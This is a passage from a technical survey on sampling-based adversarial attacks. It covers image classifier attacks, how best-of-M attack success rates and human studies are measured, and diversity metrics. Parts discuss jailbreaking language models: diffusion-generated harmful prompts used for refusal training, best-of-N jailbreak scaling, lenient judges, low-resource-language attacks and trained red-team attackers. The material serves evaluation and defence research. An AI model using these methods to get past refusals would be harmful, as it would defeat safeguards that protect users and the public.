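A yes-or-no answer provides no gradient to train on, so the method adds Gaussian noise to the velocity during training. The gradient of the success probability is then the success rate times the average, over successful runs, of the gradient of the log probability of the noisy velocities. As in NATTACK, the update makes the moves in successful runs more likely, but this method trains one network for all images. After training, the method turns off the noise, and its outputs vary because the starting point is random.

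To keep the true label, the generator starts from a mixture of 80% clean image and 20% noise and takes 15 steps. Huan and colleagues trained the generator on four fifths of each test set and evaluated it on the rest, with one generated image per original.

| Classifier | Clean images | Gaussian noise of equal L2 size | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | 99.1% | 99.2% | 18.7% |
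| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 82.3% | 28.2% |

The drop in accuracy overstates the attack's success. A few 1s became real 7s, and these count as successes because the constraint is based on the assumption that the label never changes. The changes to the images are also larger than those made by leading attacks that use only labels, since nothing in the objective limits their L2 size. Training took about 12 hours for MNIST and 34 for CIFAR-10, but after that, attacking a new image needs no queries. Defences that look for many similar queries are less effective against this attack, because its training queries can all come from different images.

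### Prompts in place of images

The same mathematics applies to a language model if a prompt x takes the place of the image and a chosen reply y takes the place of the target class. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) measures how natural a prompt is, as p_dis does for images, and p(y | x) measures how likely the reply is, as exp(−f) does when f is cross-entropy. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) uses this distribution to train models to refuse harmful requests. Earlier adversarial training searched for the worst perturbation of each prompt in a small, fixed set. Models trained that way could still fail when someone translated a request or put it in the past tense.

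An ordinary language model writes from left to right and gives p(y | x), but it does not directly generate prompts for a fixed reply. A diffusion language model can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so it can hold the reply fixed and generate the prompt. Hu and colleagues used LLaDA, a pretrained diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They did not fit it to the model under attack, so the variety of its prompts comes from its training on ordinary text and does not require an entropy term.

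The model under attack enters through a filter. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the diffusion model generated 1,000 candidate prompts. Hu and colleagues ran these on the model they wanted to protect, scored the replies with an automatic judge, and kept the 16 highest-scoring prompts, for 1,600 in all. Training then minimises

E_{x, y}[ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(y_refusal | x + δ) ) ] + λ·KL

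The inner step changes the vectors that represent the prompt's words to make the harmful reply more likely and a refusal less likely. The outer step adjusts the model's weights to reverse this. The KL term keeps the model's answers in ordinary conversations close to its earlier ones. The method combines a distribution over prompts with a point attack on each one.

Their theorem bounds the difference between the average worst-case loss over real language and over the diffusion model's samples by 2Mε. M is the largest magnitude the loss can have, and ε is the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions given a reply. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2. The theorem is sound but gives little assurance in practice, because nobody knows the real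 distribution well enough to compute ε and a log-probability loss has no natural upper limit. The filter also changes the distribution that the theorem describes.

The table shows results on 100 behaviours from a separate benchmark. In the second column, a behaviour counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the score on XSTest, which measures whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

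| Model and training | Broken by any attack | Broken by diffusion-generated prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 100% | 98% | 66.0% |
| Fixed prompts, perturbed vectors | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Best earlier method (MixAT) | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 88% | 23% | 53.6% |
| Diffusion prompts and perturbation | 36% | 32% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 99% | 74.8% |
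| Fixed prompts, perturbed vectors | 93% | 92% | 54.4% |
| Best earlier method (MixAT) | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Diffusion prompts and perturbation | 18% | 14% | 46.4% |

Both parts of the method contribute to its large gain. With diffusion prompts alone, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt still broke 88% of behaviours on Llama3-8B. But nearly all of the advantage over MixAT comes from one attack, which generates prompts with the same technique that produced the training data. MixAT already held each of the other four attacks to a success rate of 5% or less on both models. The comparison doesn't include translation or past-tense rewording, the failures that motivated the work, so it is weaker evidence that the method closes the gap in general.

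In two further experiments, Hu and colleagues varied the prompts used to train Llama3-8B. Training on the 16 highest-scoring prompts per behaviour instead of a single high-scoring one reduced the success rate of diffusion-generated attacks from 54% to 22%, which supports covering a distribution. Training on the 16 lowest-scoring candidates resulted in a 61% success rate, worse than with the single high-scoring prompt. They interpret this as evidence that training prompts must be natural triggers for the harmful reply. However, the filter ranks prompts by how well they work on the model being trained, so the experiment shows that effective prompts help, but not how natural they need to be.

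## Measuring success rates

Hu and colleagues recorded a success on a harmful behaviour if any of five attacks worked, while Huan and colleagues generated one image per original and counted the classifier's mistakes. Both results are attack success rates, but they aren't directly comparable because only Hu and colleagues gave the attacker several tries. Sampling makes this problem worse, because someone who has a distribution can draw from it as often as time allows, choose which draws to report and choose what counts as a success.

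### Rates that share a name

Call an original together with a target class a pair, and let p be the probability that one draw from the sampler makes the victim classifier output that target. The average of p over all pairs is the per-draw success rate. If the attacker draws M samples per pair and reports the best one, the pair fails only when all M draws fail, so the best-of-M success rate is the average over pairs of

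1 − (1 − p)^M

If the attacker keeps drawing until a sample succeeds, the success rate is 100% by construction. The difficulty of the attack then shows only in the number of draws, which averages 1/p when each draw succeeds independently with probability p.

Suppose an experiment has two pairs, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.02. The per-draw rate is 26%. The best-of-10 rate is 59%, because the easy pair almost always succeeds and the hard pair succeeds 18% of the time. After filtering, the rate is 100%, but a success takes an average of 2 draws for the easy pair and 50 for the hard one.

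A paper can also relax the success criterion from top-1, where the target must have the largest logit, to top-k, where its logit need only be among the k largest. If a classifier ranked 1,000 classes at random, the target would be in the top 5 for 0.5% of images and in the top 100 for 10%.

Transfer rates are usually higher when the attacker tests the second classifier only on samples that fooled the surrogate, rather than on every sample. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, makes its examples on ResNet-50 by default and tests them on other networks. It uses 1,000 images with both correct and target labels, and allows 10 steps for an untargeted attack but 300 for a targeted one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) applies a stricter rule, testing an image only if every system under comparison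 classifies it correctly before the attack, so that ordinary errors do not count as successes.

The strictest success rate, used by Fazlija and colleagues, counts an image only if it fools the model and people still recognise the original in it. Most papers report separate percentages for the classifier and for people. If the classifier outputs the target for a share a of the examples, and annotators recognise the original in a share h, then both happen for at least a + h − 1 of them and at most the smaller of a and h.

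### Handwritten digits

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared PGD, sampling and stAdv, an attack that moves pixels to new positions, using 1,800 targeted examples per method. They took 20 MNIST test digits from each class and, for each digit, made one example for each of the nine wrong classes. The victim was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Five annotators classified the examples, with 10 seconds per judgement. The table gives percentages.

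| Test | PGD | Sampling, Gaussian distance | stAdv | Sampling, learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators name the original digit | 88.4 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| Victim outputs the target | 25.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 100.0 |
| Transfer: same design, normal training | 15.1 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 61.4 |
| Transfer: ResNet, normal training | 10.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
| Transfer: ResNet, adversarial training | 7.2 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
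| Transfer: network with a certified defence | 10.7 | 12.3 | 20.8 | 39.2 |

The 100% in the second row comes from discarding failures. The other three columns show no such filtering, so their rates aren't directly comparable with it. If every pair were equally easy for the Gaussian sampler, ten draws per pair would raise its rate from 30.2% to 97.3%.

The filter also affects the transfer rows. PGD fooled the victim on 25.3% of the pairs and the normally trained network of the same design on 15.1%. If every example that fooled the second network also fooled the first, 15.1/25.3 = 60% of PGD's successes transferred, close to the 61.4% for the learned distance. On the normally trained ResNet, the same calculation gives 40% for PGD and 43% for stAdv, against 24.3% for the learned distance. The PGD and stAdv figures are upper limits, because an example that fails against a robust victim may still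 fool a weaker network. The pairs on which PGD succeeds are also probably the easy ones. Still, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the learned distance from the effect of the filter.

The learned distance has a clearer advantage when an example must both fool the victim and keep its digit. All of its examples fooled the victim, and 92.6% also kept their digit. For PGD, the figure for doing both is between 13.7% and 25.3%. Part of this advantage comes from the pipeline ranking the successful examples with an auxiliary classifier.

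### Photographs, without a target

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs without people and made one untargeted example of each, explaining that 1,000 classes are too many to target one by one. The results therefore don't measure how often the method reaches a chosen class. The attacked model was a normally trained ResNet-50, and the attacks used for comparison mainly change colours. One of them, NCF (Natural Color Fool), recolours the parts of a photograph separately.

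The human test for photographs differed from the one for digits. Annotators saw the original and the altered photograph side by side and had 10 seconds to pick the one a computer had modified. A wrong pick counted as a success for the attack, so a 50% success rate would mean people could not tell the two apart.

| Attack | Annotators picked wrongly | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on eight other classifiers |
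|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2.6% | 94.2% | 66.2% |
| cAdv | 16.9% | 93.3% | 55.2% |
| ACE | 11.2% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| ColorFool | 6.7% | 90.4% | 50.3% |
| Sampling, c = 5 | 31.2% | 84.5% | 51.6% |
| Sampling, c = 10 | 28.3% | 88.4% | 55.9% |
| Sampling, c = 20 | 25.4% | 91.3% | 59.6% |

If an annotator either spots the altered photograph or guesses, the share of guesses is twice the share of wrong picks. By this estimate, annotators guessed 62% of the time at c = 5 and 51% at c = 20, but only 5% for NCF. The changes made by sampling are thus much less obvious than NCF's recolouring, though people still noticed them often. NCF transfers best and is the easiest to detect. At c = 20, sampling beats the other three attacks on both transfer and the human test, with a similar success rate on ResNet-50.

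Some of these successes may be ordinary classification errors. A fine-tuned model that shifts a dog's pose can cause ResNet-50 to predict a similar breed without any attack, and an untargeted test counts that as a success. The comparison gives no success rates for the unaltered photographs or for samples drawn without the classifier's gradient.

It is also unclear how many draws per photograph the published 84.5% is based on. The command documented in andiac's repository draws six samples per photograph at a guidance scale of 5, but the paper describes one example per photograph. If the 84.5% came from single draws, it is the per-draw rate. If it is a best-of-6 rate, the per-draw rate could be anywhere from 27%, if all photographs were equally easy, to 84.5%, if the attack always succeeded on some photographs and never on the others.

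### Twenty-six objects and thirty targets

In their 2025 paper on concepts, Zhang and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 780 pairs, matching each of 26 objects with each of 30 randomly selected ImageNet classes. They compared the concept attack with its single-photograph version, using c = 30 and M = 10 for both, and with three published attacks. Two of these, ACA and DiffAttack, change an image inside the compressed representation that Stable Diffusion uses.

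| Attack | Target ranked first by ResNet-50 | Target in DenseNet-161's top 5 | Annotators saw the "same item" | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.15% | 1.41% | 18.6% | 0.873 |
| ACA | 6.03% | 2.05% | 28.1% | 0.786 |
| DiffAttack | 84.23% | 7.44% | 75.8% | 0.809 |
| Single photograph | 59.23% | 3.97% | 80.4% | 0.858 |
| Concept, conservative choice | 97.82% | 3.85% | 96.5% | 0.828 |
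| Concept, aggressive choice | 97.82% | 11.54% | 88.1% | 0.804 |

NCF's collapse from 94.2% on the earlier test to 1.15% here shows how much harder a chosen target is than any wrong class.

The concept attack leads by a wide margin partly because it gets ten draws. With one draw it succeeded on 81.41% of the pairs, slightly below DiffAttack's 84.23%, a difference within sampling error. The concept attack is also slower. Fine-tuning takes 8 hours per concept and generating the concept's images takes about 20 minutes, which comes to 17 minutes per pair when spread over 30 targets. Each adversarial image then takes 75 seconds. DiffAttack needs no preparation and takes 12 seconds. Extra runs of DiffAttack might not help much, however, because its sampler is deterministic, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods are not designed to give a different result each time.

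The advantage over the single-photograph version does not depend on M. With one draw each, the success rate was 81.41%, against 26.03% for the single-photograph version. The advantage also held for other victim models. The best-of-10 rates were 97.31% against 51.15% on MobileNet v2, and 85.51% against 63.85% on ViT-Base, a transformer.

Transfer was low for every method. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, no attack made another classifier rank the target first more than 2.82% of the time, and top-5 rates stayed below 12%. Zhang and colleagues explain that two classifiers' victim distributions overlap mainly on images that plainly show the target object, which their attack is meant to avoid.

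Choosing among ten draws can reduce transfer. Under the conservative rule, which picks the least confident success, the share of concept samples with the target in ResNet-152's top 100 fell from 43.85% at M = 1 to 35.13% at M = 10, while success on the surrogate rose. For the single photograph, the share rose from 21.79% to 26.79%, but far fewer pairs had several successes to choose from. A random ranking would give 10%.

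The results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 need more caution. Zhang and colleagues report a best-of-10 rate of 61.28% for the single-photograph attack, slightly higher than on the normally trained network. Fazlija and colleagues report only 8.1% for the 2023 method with full access to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At 8.1% per try, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed at most 57% of the time, so the number of draws could explain much of the gap, although a targeted attack should be harder. Oddly, the images made against this network and those made against ConvNeXt also score within 0.02 of each other on MUSIQ-KonIQ, an automatic measure of image quality, for five of the six methods, while scores for the other victim networks differ by far more. These results should be rerun independently.

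### What people and CLIP call similar

The concept paper measures similarity in two ways. Five annotators voted on whether an adversarial image and its original showed the "same item". CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity score measures how closely two lists agree.

The two measures' rankings of the attacks are nearly uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.14). NCF has the highest CLIP similarity, but annotators accepted only 18.6% of its images. The conservative concept attack has the highest acceptance rate and the third-highest CLIP similarity. The rankings probably differ because the measures respond to different changes. NCF keeps the outlines but changes the colours, and annotators were told to answer "No" when a colour difference made the item hard to recognise. The concept attack changes the pose and background,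 which lowers CLIP similarity but was not mentioned in the instructions. Annotators' votes fit the goal of a concept attack better, since it only has to preserve the object, but they do not show whether people would notice that an image was generated.

Based on the votes and success rates combined, at least 94.4% of the concept attack's conservative images both fooled ResNet-50 and kept the item, compared with at most 75.8% of DiffAttack's images.

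Zhang and colleagues also report seven automatic quality measures that need no reference image. Both concept variants scored higher than every competing attack on all seven. On two of the measures, both variants also scored higher than the original photographs (for example, the conservative variant scored 4.53 on MUSIQ-AVA, against 4.38 for the originals). These two measures predict how much people like a picture, not whether it looks untouched, so the polish a generator adds raises the score.

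Participants in the two papers' human studies identified a digit, picked out the photograph a computer had altered, or judged whether an item was the same, so the studies' percentages can't be combined into one scale. Fazlija and colleagues argue that earlier human studies of unrestricted attacks, including the 2023 paper's, don't measure imperceptibility adequately. Their study used 346 participants, excluded people who failed a colour-vision test or a comprehension check, and fixed in advance how large a difference in ratings still counted as imperceptible. Five annotators can show that a recolouring is obvious, but they are too few to show how a wider population would judge a subtle change.

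### Ten draws and unequal pairs

Zhang and colleagues varied M for both versions of their attack, which makes it possible to work out how evenly success is spread over the pairs. For a given per-draw rate, the best-of-M rate is highest when every pair is equally easy. With a per-draw rate of 26.03%, that gives

1 − (1 − 0.2603)^10 = 95.1%

The observed rate was 59.23%, so the pairs cannot have been equally easy.

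| Pairs with a success | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single photograph, observed | 26.03% | 50.38% | 59.23% |
| Single photograph, if all pairs were equally easy | 26.0% | 77.9% | 95.1% |
| Single photograph, beta distribution of p | 26.1% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| Concept, observed | 81.41% | 96.28% | 97.82% |
| Concept, if all pairs were equally easy | 81.4% | 99.98% | more than 99.99% |

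After ten draws, 318 of the 780 single-photograph pairs had no success. If every pair had the same success rate, about 38 would have had none. The method may be unable to succeed on some of these pairs and may succeed only rarely on others. The 28 pairs that match a dog with a dog breed are too few to explain the variation between pairs, so it must mostly reflect other differences between objects, photographs and targets. For the concept attack, 17 pairs failed on all ten draws, whereas almost certainly none would have if every pair had the same success rate.

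Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern when a language model makes many attempts at a maths problem, or an attacker makes many attempts at a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over all problems falls much more slowly when many problems have a very small chance of success per attempt, because those problems account for most of the remaining failures.

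*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The failure rate after M draws then falls roughly as M^(−α). For the single-photograph attack, α = 0.31 and β = 0.88 reproduce all three observed rates to within 0.3 points, as the table shows. Under this fit, about 23% of the pairs have a per-draw rate below 1%. A hundred draws per pair would succeed on about 80% of pairs and a thousand on about 90%. Reaching 95% would take about 9,300 draws per pair, compared with ten if every pair had the same per-draw rate.

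The extrapolation is much less certain than the fit, since it rests on two parameters fitted to three numbers, and ten draws provide little information about pairs that succeed once in a thousand. But the main finding doesn't depend on the beta distribution. The 26% per-draw rate is an average over pairs, and an attacker's chance depends on the particular photograph and target. Some attackers would succeed on most draws, and others would probably run out of time.

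### Comparing two attacks

The same problem arises with language models, because researchers can also ask a model for as many replies as they like. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement. Their main example is a study that reported 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another. The first figure used the best of 392 replies to each prompt, and the second used a single reply. A prompt that yields a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 98% chance of yielding at least one in 392 tries.

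One simple baseline was to send unaltered harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. Other researchers had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although with a different judge. For an image sampler, the equivalent baseline is M unguided draws from p_dis, which would show how much of the concept attack's 97.82% success rate comes from guidance.

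Matching M at one value is not enough, because the ranking of two attacks can change with M. Feng, Liu and colleagues found that an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that was weaker than its rival at one attempt was stronger at 15 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on the language model Vicuna. An attack that rewrites the request beat one that hides it in a layered story by 32 points, but trailed it by 50 when both were limited to five candidate replies. They also changed the structure of the rewriting search, so the limit on replies may not be the only cause. Reporting the success rate as a curve over M would show such crossings.

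An attacker may also need a method that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines a success rate in which the number of repeats that must succeed is adjustable, and warns that the rate can drop sharply as this number rises from 1 to 10. In the beta fit above, 59% of the single-photograph pairs succeed at least once in ten draws, but only 4% succeed in all ten.

The measured success rate depends on the judge as much as on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks written in rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when another language model rated how useful the reply was. Many of the replies had only translated the request. A lenient judge inflates the success rate more when an attack keeps the best of many tries. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failures, it has a 64%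 chance of passing at least one of 50 failures. Image attacks have the same problem when a second classifier, rather than a person, decides whether a sample still shows the original, as in the digit pipeline.

M is also a poor measure of compute, since one draw may take 12 seconds or 75. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based image attacks, fixes the number of forward and backward passes through the classifier. A diffusion sampler also needs passes through the denoiser, so a fair comparison would count those too or use total GPU time, including fine-tuning. A sample that needs 250 guided steps takes much more compute than a 10-step PGD attack, even if both count as one try.

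The 59.23% success rate is also less certain than it would be with 780 independent pairs, because 30 pairs share each object and its fine-tuned model. Independent pairs would give a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way at 95% confidence. In the extreme case where success depended only on the object, there would be 26 independent results and the margin would be about 19 points. Resampling whole objects and whole targets, instead of individual pairs, gives a safer estimate of the margin.

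The most useful addition would be the number of successes out of M for every pair, along with M and the total compute. Ten draws give only a rough estimate for any single pair, since a pair with no success in ten could still have a per-draw rate as high as 26%. Taken together, though, the counts give a good estimate of how the rates vary across pairs. In simulations with 159 prompts, Feng, Liu and colleagues got much better estimates of the two beta parameters from ten attempts per prompt than from five, and the estimates from 50 attempts were almost as good as those from 1,000. Anyone who has run a best-of-10 attack already has the samples needed to report these counts.

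## Measuring diversity

Counting successes for each pair shows how often a sampler reaches the target, but not whether its images differ from one another. Ten successes out of ten may all be near-copies of one image, and so show only one way to fool the classifier.

### What should count as variety

Diversity here means variety among the successful samples for one original image and one target class. Failures don't count, because a weakly guided sampler can produce a wide variety of images that don't fool the classifier.

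Variety across originals doesn't count as diversity either. A sampler that returned one fixed image for each of 26 objects would look diverse in a picture grid because the objects differ. Diversity therefore has to be measured separately for each pair and then averaged.

Noise is harder to exclude. If p_dis is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 on an MNIST digit, two noisy copies of the digit are about 4.0 apart in L2 distance, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Closing a small gap in a stroke by turning three pixels from black to white moves the digit by only 1.7, even though people would see the closed gap and overlook the noise.

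### Mean pairwise distance

For m successful samples, the simplest measure averages the distance d over all pairs of samples:

MPD = (2 / (m(m−1))) · Σ_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)

If d is the L2 distance between pixels, the result mostly reflects noise. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a pretrained network and adds up the squared differences between their activations in several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Another option is one minus the cosine similarity between the images' embeddings (lists of numbers from a network such as CLIP). The victim classifier is a poor choice of network because it classifies every successful sample as the target.

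Suppose ten samples fall into two clusters, with distance 0 inside a cluster and 1 between them. If nine are in cluster A and one is in B, 9 of the 45 pairs span both clusters and the mean distance is 0.2. An even split gives 0.56. With many samples spread evenly over k clusters, the mean distance approaches 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two clusters, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Adding more clusters then raises it only slightly.

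Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items that differed only in the number of categories, the evenness of their sizes or the separation between them. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did well on simulated vectors, but its rank correlation with the true order fell to about half on Wikipedia sentences. They advise against using it. Graph entropy, computed on a graph that links the items, was the best single measure, followed by the Vendi score. They didn't test images, so the ranking may differ for them.

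### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define diversity as an effective number of distinct samples. The user picks a similarity function that gives 1 for identical samples and computes the m-by-m matrix K of similarities. The eigenvalues λ_i of K/m are never negative and add up to one, so they have an entropy:

VS = exp( −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i )

The score is 1 if all the samples are identical and m, the number of samples, if they are completely dissimilar. For two samples with similarity 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 1.75 effective samples.

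*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that if clusters are completely dissimilar and the images inside each are identical, the eigenvalues equal the clusters' shares. Shares of 90% and 10% give a score of 1.38. It also extends the score to other orders of the Hill numbers, a family of effective counts from ecology. Order zero counts every cluster equally and gives 2. Infinite order depends only on the largest share and gives 1/0.9 = 1.11.

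Real clusters have variety inside them, and this can hide a missed cluster. When nothing in A resembles anything in B, Friedman and Dieng's partitioning rule gives

VS = exp(H) · VS_A^0.9 · VS_B^0.1

where H is the entropy of the two shares. Suppose A contains 30 effective samples and B contains copies of one image. An exact sampler scores 1.38 · 30^0.9 = 29.6, while a sampler that never finds B scores 30. Missing the rare cluster raises the score.

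The Vendi score also depends on the similarity function. For ten noisy copies of one digit, each 4.0 from the others, with similarity exp(−distance²/(2h²)), the score is 10, the maximum, when h = 1 and 1.5 when h = 10. A sensible check on the similarity function is to score noisy copies of a single successful image, which should give a value close to 1.

### Recall and coverage

Recall measures diversity as the share of a reference sample that the generated samples reach. The usual version draws a ball around each generated sample, out to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, and counts the reference samples inside at least one ball. One stray generated image can have a huge ball and inflate the result. Coverage draws the balls around the N reference samples y_j instead:

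coverage = (1/N) · Σ_j [1 if some generated sample lies in the ball around y_j, otherwise 0]

If the reference has 90 images in A and 10 in B, a sampler that only finds A can reach at most 90%. With 99 images in A and one in B, missing B lowers the maximum by only one point.

A reference sample is rarely available for targeted attacks. Under a norm limit, multilevel splitting can draw one from the restricted distribution. For a learned p_dis, a practical substitute is to pool the successful examples from every method being compared, though this can't reveal a cluster that all of them missed.

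### Do two sets come from the same distribution?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set to the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent samples from one distribution, y and y′ are independent samples from the other, and k is a similarity function. For a reference with shares of 90% and 10% and a sampler that misses B, the expression equals 1 + 0.82 − 2·0.9 = 0.02. Randomly reassigning the samples to the two sets many times, and recomputing the value each time, tests whether a value like this could be due to chance.

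A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses its accuracy on held-out samples as the measure. With equal numbers from each set, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. In the same case TV is 0.1, so the best possible classifier gets only 55%. A classifier may also reach 100% for reasons unrelated to diversity, such as traces left by different denoisers.

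The Fréchet distance fits a Gaussian to each set, usually in an embedding, and compares the means μ and covariances Σ:

FD² = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + trace(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^(1/2))

In one dimension, FD² is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If A is at 0 and B is at 10, each with standard deviation 1, the reference has mean 1 and standard deviation 3.16. A sampler that misses B has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so FD² = 1 + 2.16² = 5.7.

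The table shows the measures for three samplers, with many samples from each. In every row except the last, images in the same cluster count as identical.

| Measure | Exact (90% A, 10% B) | Misses B | Even (50% A, 50% B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Vendi score | 1.38 | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MMD² | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Best classifier accuracy | 50% | 55% | 70% |
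| Fréchet distance, squared | 0 | 5.7 | 19.8 |

The even sampler scores worse than the sampler that misses B entirely on the three comparisons at the bottom. That ranking is right for someone who wants samples that follow a stated distribution, but not for a defender who wants to see every kind of failure. Coverage suits the defender because it penalises missing a cluster and ignores errors in the clusters' shares.

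The Fréchet distance also doesn't capture shape. A single bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 3.16 has a distance of zero from the reference, yet 23% of its samples lie between 3 and 7, where the reference has about 0.1%. The DPAC comparison computes each FID from 1,300 images, which are too few to give a full-rank covariance matrix for the 2,048 features that FID usually uses.

All of these measures need enough samples to include the rare cluster. Ten exact draws miss a 10% cluster 35% of the time, and it takes 29 draws to push that below 5%. If one set of 100 samples has ten in cluster B and another set of 100 has none, randomly shuffling the samples between the sets would produce a split this uneven only about 0.15% of the time.

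### GuidedRay: variety in the search

The clearest measurements of variety in targeted image attacks concern the candidates an attacker tries, not the finished examples. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only the predicted label. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so a search direction is a list of plus and minus signs. GuidedRay takes the signs from a real image of the target class, raising a pixel where that image is brighter than the original and lowering it elsewhere. It gets more directions by varying the target image with noise, rotation, cropping and colour changes.

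Two measures describe the candidates. The sign change ratio is the share of signs that differ from those of the starting direction. The average pairwise cosine similarity is taken over all pairs of directions. For sign directions, a similarity of 0.91 means two directions agree on 96% of the pixel values, and 0.32 means they agree on 66%.

On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues generated sets of 200 directions in 100 trials and grouped the candidates by sign change ratio.

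| Candidates | Sign change ratio | Average pairwise similarity | Directions that reach the target | Sets with at least one such direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least changed | 0.03 | 0.91 | 38.1% | 73% |
| Middle | 0.26 | 0.50 | 39.4% | 92% |
| Most changed | 0.43 | 0.32 | 40.3% | 98% |

More varied sets failed less often as a whole, though variety hardly changed the quality of a single direction. If 200 directions each had an independent 38% chance of success, a set would practically never fail, but 27% of the least varied sets did, because near-copies fail together. Diversity is therefore useful to an attacker with a limited number of tries.

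Yuan and colleagues warn that indiscriminate variety may discard the useful information in the target image, but they didn't test a varied set built without target images. The closest evidence is a comparison of single directions. Directions taken from an image of the target class reached the target 38.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet, compared with 21.5% and 0.5% for directions from an image of some other class. Using a target-class image therefore raised the success rate on both datasets, by about twentyfold on ImageNet.

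In the full attack, using ten target images instead of one lowered the average similarity on ImageNet from 0.449 to 0.343 and raised the share of attacks that found a starting direction from 42.0% to 75.1%. But ten images also carry more information about the target than one, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone.

### Generated prompts

For language models, Hu and colleagues measured the variety of attack prompts by the mean pairwise cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. Prompts from the diffusion language model had a similarity of 0.178, lower than that of prompts from GCG, which optimises a string of characters, or BoN, which tries random variations of a request.

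The figure supports the claim that the diffusion prompts are varied, but it doesn't isolate variety among prompts for the same harmful behaviour, which is what matters here. The paper doesn't specify whether both prompts in a pair ask for the same behaviour. If the pairs were drawn at random across 100 equally common behaviours, 99% of them would contain prompts for different behaviours, and differences in topic alone would keep the similarity low. Hu and colleagues also used the embedding model MiniLM. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance computed with MiniLM was weak at detecting both the number of categories and their balance.

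### The concept paper reports no diversity score

Zhang and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 2025 concept paper that concept-based attacks yield "more diverse adversarial examples", but they report no diversity score in the main text or the appendices. Their closest measure is CLIP similarity to the original. This doesn't measure diversity, because ten copies of one image would have the same average similarity to the original as that single image.

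The claim is plausible, since a concept's p_dis covers many poses and backgrounds. But a varied p_dis doesn't guarantee varied successful examples, which may all show one pose that the classifier tends to misclassify.

The ten draws behind each best-of-10 result would be enough for a rough test of diversity. At the reported per-draw success rates, the concept attack would average about eight successes per pair and the single-photograph version about 2.6. Under the beta distribution fitted to the single-photograph results, about 46% of its pairs would have at least two successes, the minimum for measuring the distance between successes.

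### Guidance strength and selection

Raising the guidance strength c always moves p_adv further from p_dis. With an exact sampler, KL(p_adv ‖ p_dis) grows with c at a rate of c times the variance of the loss under p_adv. Raising c usually also reduces diversity, but not in the Gaussian example with the loss −x, where the width stays the same, and not among the successful adversarial examples under the margin loss.

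Under cross-entropy, a high c makes the successful examples less diverse. In the earlier example with two regions of very different size, the effective number of regions is 1.06 at c = 5, rises to 2 at c = 14.1, and falls to 1.23 at c = 20 and 1.00 at c = 30. The concept experiments used only c = 30, so they don't show how c affects diversity.

Training an attacker for success can have a similar effect. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, rewarded a language model for attacks that worked on another model, with a small penalty for departing from its original version. This resembles the trade-off that defines p_adv. After 24 updates, the mean distance between attacks on the same behaviour had fallen to 0.61–0.63 of its starting value in all three runs, and the success rate on the first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

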